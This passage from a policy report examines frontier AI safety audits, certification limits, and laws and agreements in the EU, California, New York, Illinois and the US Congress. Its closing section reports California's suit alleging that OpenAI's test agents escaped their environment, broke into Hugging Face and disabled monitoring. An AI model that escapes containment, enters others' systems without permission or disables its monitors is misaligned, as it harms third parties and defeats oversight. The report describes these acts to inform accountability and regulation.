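Companies may weaken their safety frameworks to make them easier to audit. If a company could lose its certificate for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. To reduce vagueness, Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers list the commitments they could not assess, and that companies replace "may" with a stated condition and response. Their example of a weak commitment is Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. These changes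 would help make promises clearer, but they would not stop companies from making undemanding ones, which are easy to audit. Publishing the old and new texts side by side, with reasons for each change, would at least show where a company had weakened its commitments.

A company could also keep its ambitious goals in the framework and put the auditable details in a separate list of controls. Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid controls can make it harder to respond to a new danger, so the company would have to be free to add controls quickly and should face a delay only when removing or loosening one.

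A harder problem is that auditors may lack the skill to assess frontier models. Teams can combine experts in auditing with experts in models, but organisations that understand models, like METR, are few and already busy. When several firms share the work, it can also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, a programme to accredit frontier auditors, and a body to oversee them, like the one that inspects American accountants. These would take years to build. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how the British government could improve the quality of the AI assurance market.

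Giving more outsiders deep access also creates more opportunities for theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for thousands of companies over two decades, but the theft of one frontier model's weights could do great harm. To reduce the risk, auditors can work on the company's premises and devices, and the company can log every file they open. These precautions make the audit slower and more expensive, but they are worth it for the most sensitive material.

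Standards also develop slowly. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the publication date of the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, four years after the international text appeared. Capability thresholds that took that long to standardise would apply to obsolete models. The usual response is to have the standard cover slow-changing matters such as internal audit, record-keeping and how to amend a halt rule, while companies keep their thresholds and tests up to date in their own frameworks. Brundage and colleagues make a similar division for audits, with annual or twice-yearly checks of governance, reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of how models behave.

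This division is sensible, but it leaves the thresholds to the companies, which have the strongest incentive to weaken them. A company needs to be able to tighten a threshold overnight when a new danger appears, but it has much less need to loosen one that quickly.

Finally, any combined certificate may give false comfort. "Certified to follow its own safety framework" sounds reassuring to someone who has not read the framework, but the wording would be the same whether the framework was strict or lax. Stating an assurance level helps only readers who know what the levels mean. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, yet a developer that had completed one could truthfully advertise that independent auditors had found no evidence of a dangerous ability. Customers would need to know that the auditors had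 spent three weeks on one system and had mostly taken the company's word for the rest. A certification body or auditor could require the company to print those limits and the date wherever it displays the result.

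## Laws and agreements that require outside checks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union regulates it under the AI Act. Most of these rules require each developer to publish its own safety framework, follow it, or both. Companies first wrote such frameworks voluntarily. Fewer rules require an outsider to check the developer's work, and very few let anyone halt a model.

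The table gives each instrument's position on the latest confirmed date. A dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Instrument | Status | Who writes the criteria | Who attests | What triggers reassessment | Who can penalise or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | The EU sets duties; the developer sets its own risk limits | The developer, usually with independent evaluators under the code | Yearly framework review; six-monthly reports on the most capable models; signs that the risk has grown | The European Commission can fine, and can restrict or recall a model |
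| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | The developer | Yearly review; a new or substantially modified model | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation; no power to halt |
| California SB 813 | Bill, introduced in 2025 | State-approved private organisations | The same organisations | Monitoring under each organisation's plan | The organisation could withdraw certification |
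| California AB 1405 | Bill, passed by the Assembly in 2025 | Sets conduct rules for auditors, not safety criteria | Auditors enrolled with the state | None | A state agency would collect reports of auditors' misconduct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026; audits start in 2028 | – | An independent auditor | Yearly audit | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | The developer | Yearly review; a new or substantially modified model | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
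| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill; a sponsor was reworking it on 1 December 2026 | The developer, within federal minimum rules | An independent auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Yearly audit; continuing assessment; a substantially modified model | Federal and state attorneys general can seek penalties; the commerce secretary can halt |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | The company | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | None specified | Nobody, under the accord itself |

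### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

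The Act leaves most of the method unspecified. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each signatory writes a framework, decides in advance what level of each risk it would find unacceptable, and gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies still choose their own thresholds, but the AI Office can read material that the public cannot and ask for reasons.

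The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The code's example of a reasonable effort is a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is realistic while so few organisations can do the work, but a company in a hurry could come to rely on it.

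Signatories review their frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models, they also update a report to the AI Office every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The company makes this judgement itself, as it does under the halt clauses companies wrote for themselves.

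The Commission can overrule the developer. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still binds it, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way. The Commission's powers concern the European market and may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

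### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish conformity

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that meet a harmonised standard benefit from a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that they comply with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. One of three European standards bodies adopts such a standard at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a developer this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

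The committee behind the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 finished it in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and did not write it to meet a request from the Commission. The European edition now in preparation will not by itself make it a harmonised standard, because the Commission also has to cite it for a particular law. European bodies adopt many international standards that are not harmonised.

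ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation set its own risk criteria, whereas the EU AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of the organisation's objectives. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That standard would not determine a frontier developer's obligations for a general-purpose model.

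A certified company will probably find compliance easier because it already keeps many of the necessary records. But if the AI Office asked the company why it considered a model's biological risk acceptable, the company would need test results and an argument about that model.

### Frameworks with legal force in the states

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Each developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors and how it takes account of national and international standards, which could include ISO/IEC 42001. When the developer releases a new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess the risk, but the law does not require a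 certificate or an audit.

SB 53 nonetheless makes it a violation of state law for a company to break a promise in its framework, where previously the company would have faced only criticism. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Without an audit, however, the attorney general has to learn of a breach in some other way, such as from an incident report or a whistleblower, whom the law protects.

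Making safety commitments legally enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less, as certification does. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's stronger promises are the hardest for California to enforce. Legislators can limit this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

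New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, which was the closest the act came to a halt rule. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

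Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI models. Developers must be audited every year, even if they decide that nothing significant has changed. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors judge the company's framework itself or only its compliance with that framework.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

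Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026 that would require both kinds of check. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, from both parties. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill came from a 269-page discussion draft that its two authors split into 11 bills.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the duties increase with a developer's size. Every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual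 audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

The annual audit would check compliance, while the IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Anthropic's risk reports weigh benefits against risks in a similar way, but under the bill the IVO would make the judgement instead of the company. The IVO would have no fixed limit on risk to apply, so one that expected AI to cure many diseases could accept a great deal of risk.

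The bill bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, though the developer may pay for the audit. It also sets the same deadline for publishing the first framework and hiring the first auditor. Some first audits could therefore cover a framework so new that the company has had few opportunities to violate it.

If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. At a hearing, the government would have to justify the order. Of these instruments, this one most clearly allows an outside assessor's finding to lead to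 a compulsory halt, and it covers models that nobody outside the company can use.

The FRONTIER Act's penalties are large enough to influence a company's decision about whether to halt. Suppose halting would cost the company $300 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would barely matter by comparison. Under the FRONTIER Act, ignoring the company's own framework for 90 days could cost up to $90 million for a single violation, at $1 million a day. Ignoring an emergency order for the same period could cost up to $900 million, at $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be criminal. Courts might impose much less than the maximum.

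The bill would also restrain the government, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. In June 2026 the president signed an order that invited developers to submit models for review before release and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. A former White House staffer argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it became licensing in practice. He notes that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and that GPT-5.6 had a limited release, apparently at the government's request. He complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A company facing an order under the FRONTIER Act would at least learn the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it.

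Anthropic has tried to influence the bill's terms. Thezvi describes a leaked draft from the company as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Calvin objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for the executive to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that he had publicly argued in June that the government should have the power to block releases.

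Nat Purser, who directs American policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted changes, according to Capitol Releases. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers a government check. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. His bill would have the National Security Agency examine models before release, within 30 days or at most 60. A developer could generally release a model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline.

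*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The July text would displace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting in general, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

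Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for frontier safety rules in both parties but describes their scope and timing as uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

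The idea of licensing private verifiers predates the bill. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to hire one. Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules quickly, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one that failed.

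Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a related plan that developers would join voluntarily in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to establish the technical facts, to keep them separate from political decisions about what to require. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, took this approach in 2025. A separate bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and barred them from knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

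In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl rejects Fathom's plan. He argues that competing verifiers will do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and price, because a developer can take its business elsewhere. His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which also had licenses and were paid by the firms they rated. In many markets, buyers want strict inspection because they bear the loss when a product fails, but Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer lax verifiers, since other people would bear much of the harm. He also notes that the plan's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not impose a meaningful penalty without losing the client's fees.

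A hypothetical example shows when his argument holds. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer, and a critical report creates a 30 per cent chance that the developer will leave. Candour would cost the verifier an average of $3 million in fees that year. If losing its licence would cost it $100 million, candour pays only if leniency raises the chance of losing the licence that year by more than 3 percentage points. A government that revoked licences only after a disaster would probably not raise the risk that much.

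The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by making verification compulsory for the largest developers, so it does not have to attract them with legal protection. The government would also have to revoke an IVO's licence, even if no disaster had occurred, if the IVO departed from its approved methods in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence, or used methods that technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to put their criticism in writing.

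Developers would still choose among the licensed IVOs, so the commercial pressure would remain. The government would also need enough experts to recognise poor verification, and Hyperdimensional doubts that the current administration has many.

Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random but thinks this would remove the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. That is too pessimistic, because verifiers could compete for pay based on accuracy instead of for clients, as the Gujarat auditors did. A government could reward verifiers for finding faults that a second team confirmed.

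### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team make sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses those controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

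These layers closely resemble the internal and external checks around ISO/IEC 42001, but the accord goes further by requiring that findings reach directors as well as executives. It is also more specific about the dangers, which include chemical and biological threats and models that hack into other systems. A certification audit might satisfy the third layer if its scope covered those controls. ITPro reports that OpenAI instead points to its agreements with four outside assessors.

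As the National Law Review points out, the accord does not define an independent auditor, set qualifications or test methods, or require anyone to publish a report. It creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, sees the freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government-run licensing. But it worries that the accord leaves the government's powers undefined. It is unclear who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and what happens to a new developer that never signed. Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care. This could affect companies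 that did not sign it, and they would not know until a lawsuit settled the question.

### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, even if no law requires a particular safety measure. It must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Cato notes that the companies that signed the accord may have given the FTC grounds to punish them if they break their commitments, because they made those commitments public.

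Consumer-protection law works best for precise promises. If a company advertised that an outside evaluator tested its monitoring every year but had never hired one, the FTC could prove the claim false from a few documents. But a company that claimed to have robust controls could argue about what "robust" means. Companies therefore have an incentive to word their promises vaguely, much as they do under auditing.

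The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012. The order required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. The assessments had not been a reliable safeguard. One covering 2015 to 2017 found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although Facebook knew by the end of 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

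On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so a breach of the accord, signed on 29 September, cannot have prompted it. The agency could still examine the companies' earlier promises. Neither report described a formal complaint against any of the companies.

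### California's suit against OpenAI

State law offers a similar route. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office had already subpoenaed the company for information, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and in October according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

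Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that the company misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. This claim does not depend on a promise, so California could win it even if every statement OpenAI made was true.

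Many of the facts come from OpenAI itself, but the legal conclusions are the state's.

| Point | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI reported these cases; they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
| OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and the attack was foreseeable | California's allegation |
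| OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive | California's allegation |
| OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law or created a public nuisance | No court has ruled |

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, it also cited its investigation of the incident, which it called extensive and transparent. OpenAI could use the fact that other developers have the same problem to argue that its testing was reasonable by the industry's standards, but this would help less against the claim that it misled the public about how it ran those tests.

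California is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, and a million such people would mean penalties of $2.5 billion for each defendant.

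The court order could matter more than the money. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor every test of its most capable models, for instance, the company could no longer drop the practice by amending its framework, and violating the order could put it in contempt of court. The judge could also require outside checks on its compliance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, so suits like this one could probably continue even if Congress displaced SB 53.

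The case may also discourage developers from being candid. Bonta uses OpenAI's own count of its incidents, its report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that looked less carefully or published less would have given him less evidence. Compulsory incident reporting reduces that incentive, because concealing a reportable incident is illegal.
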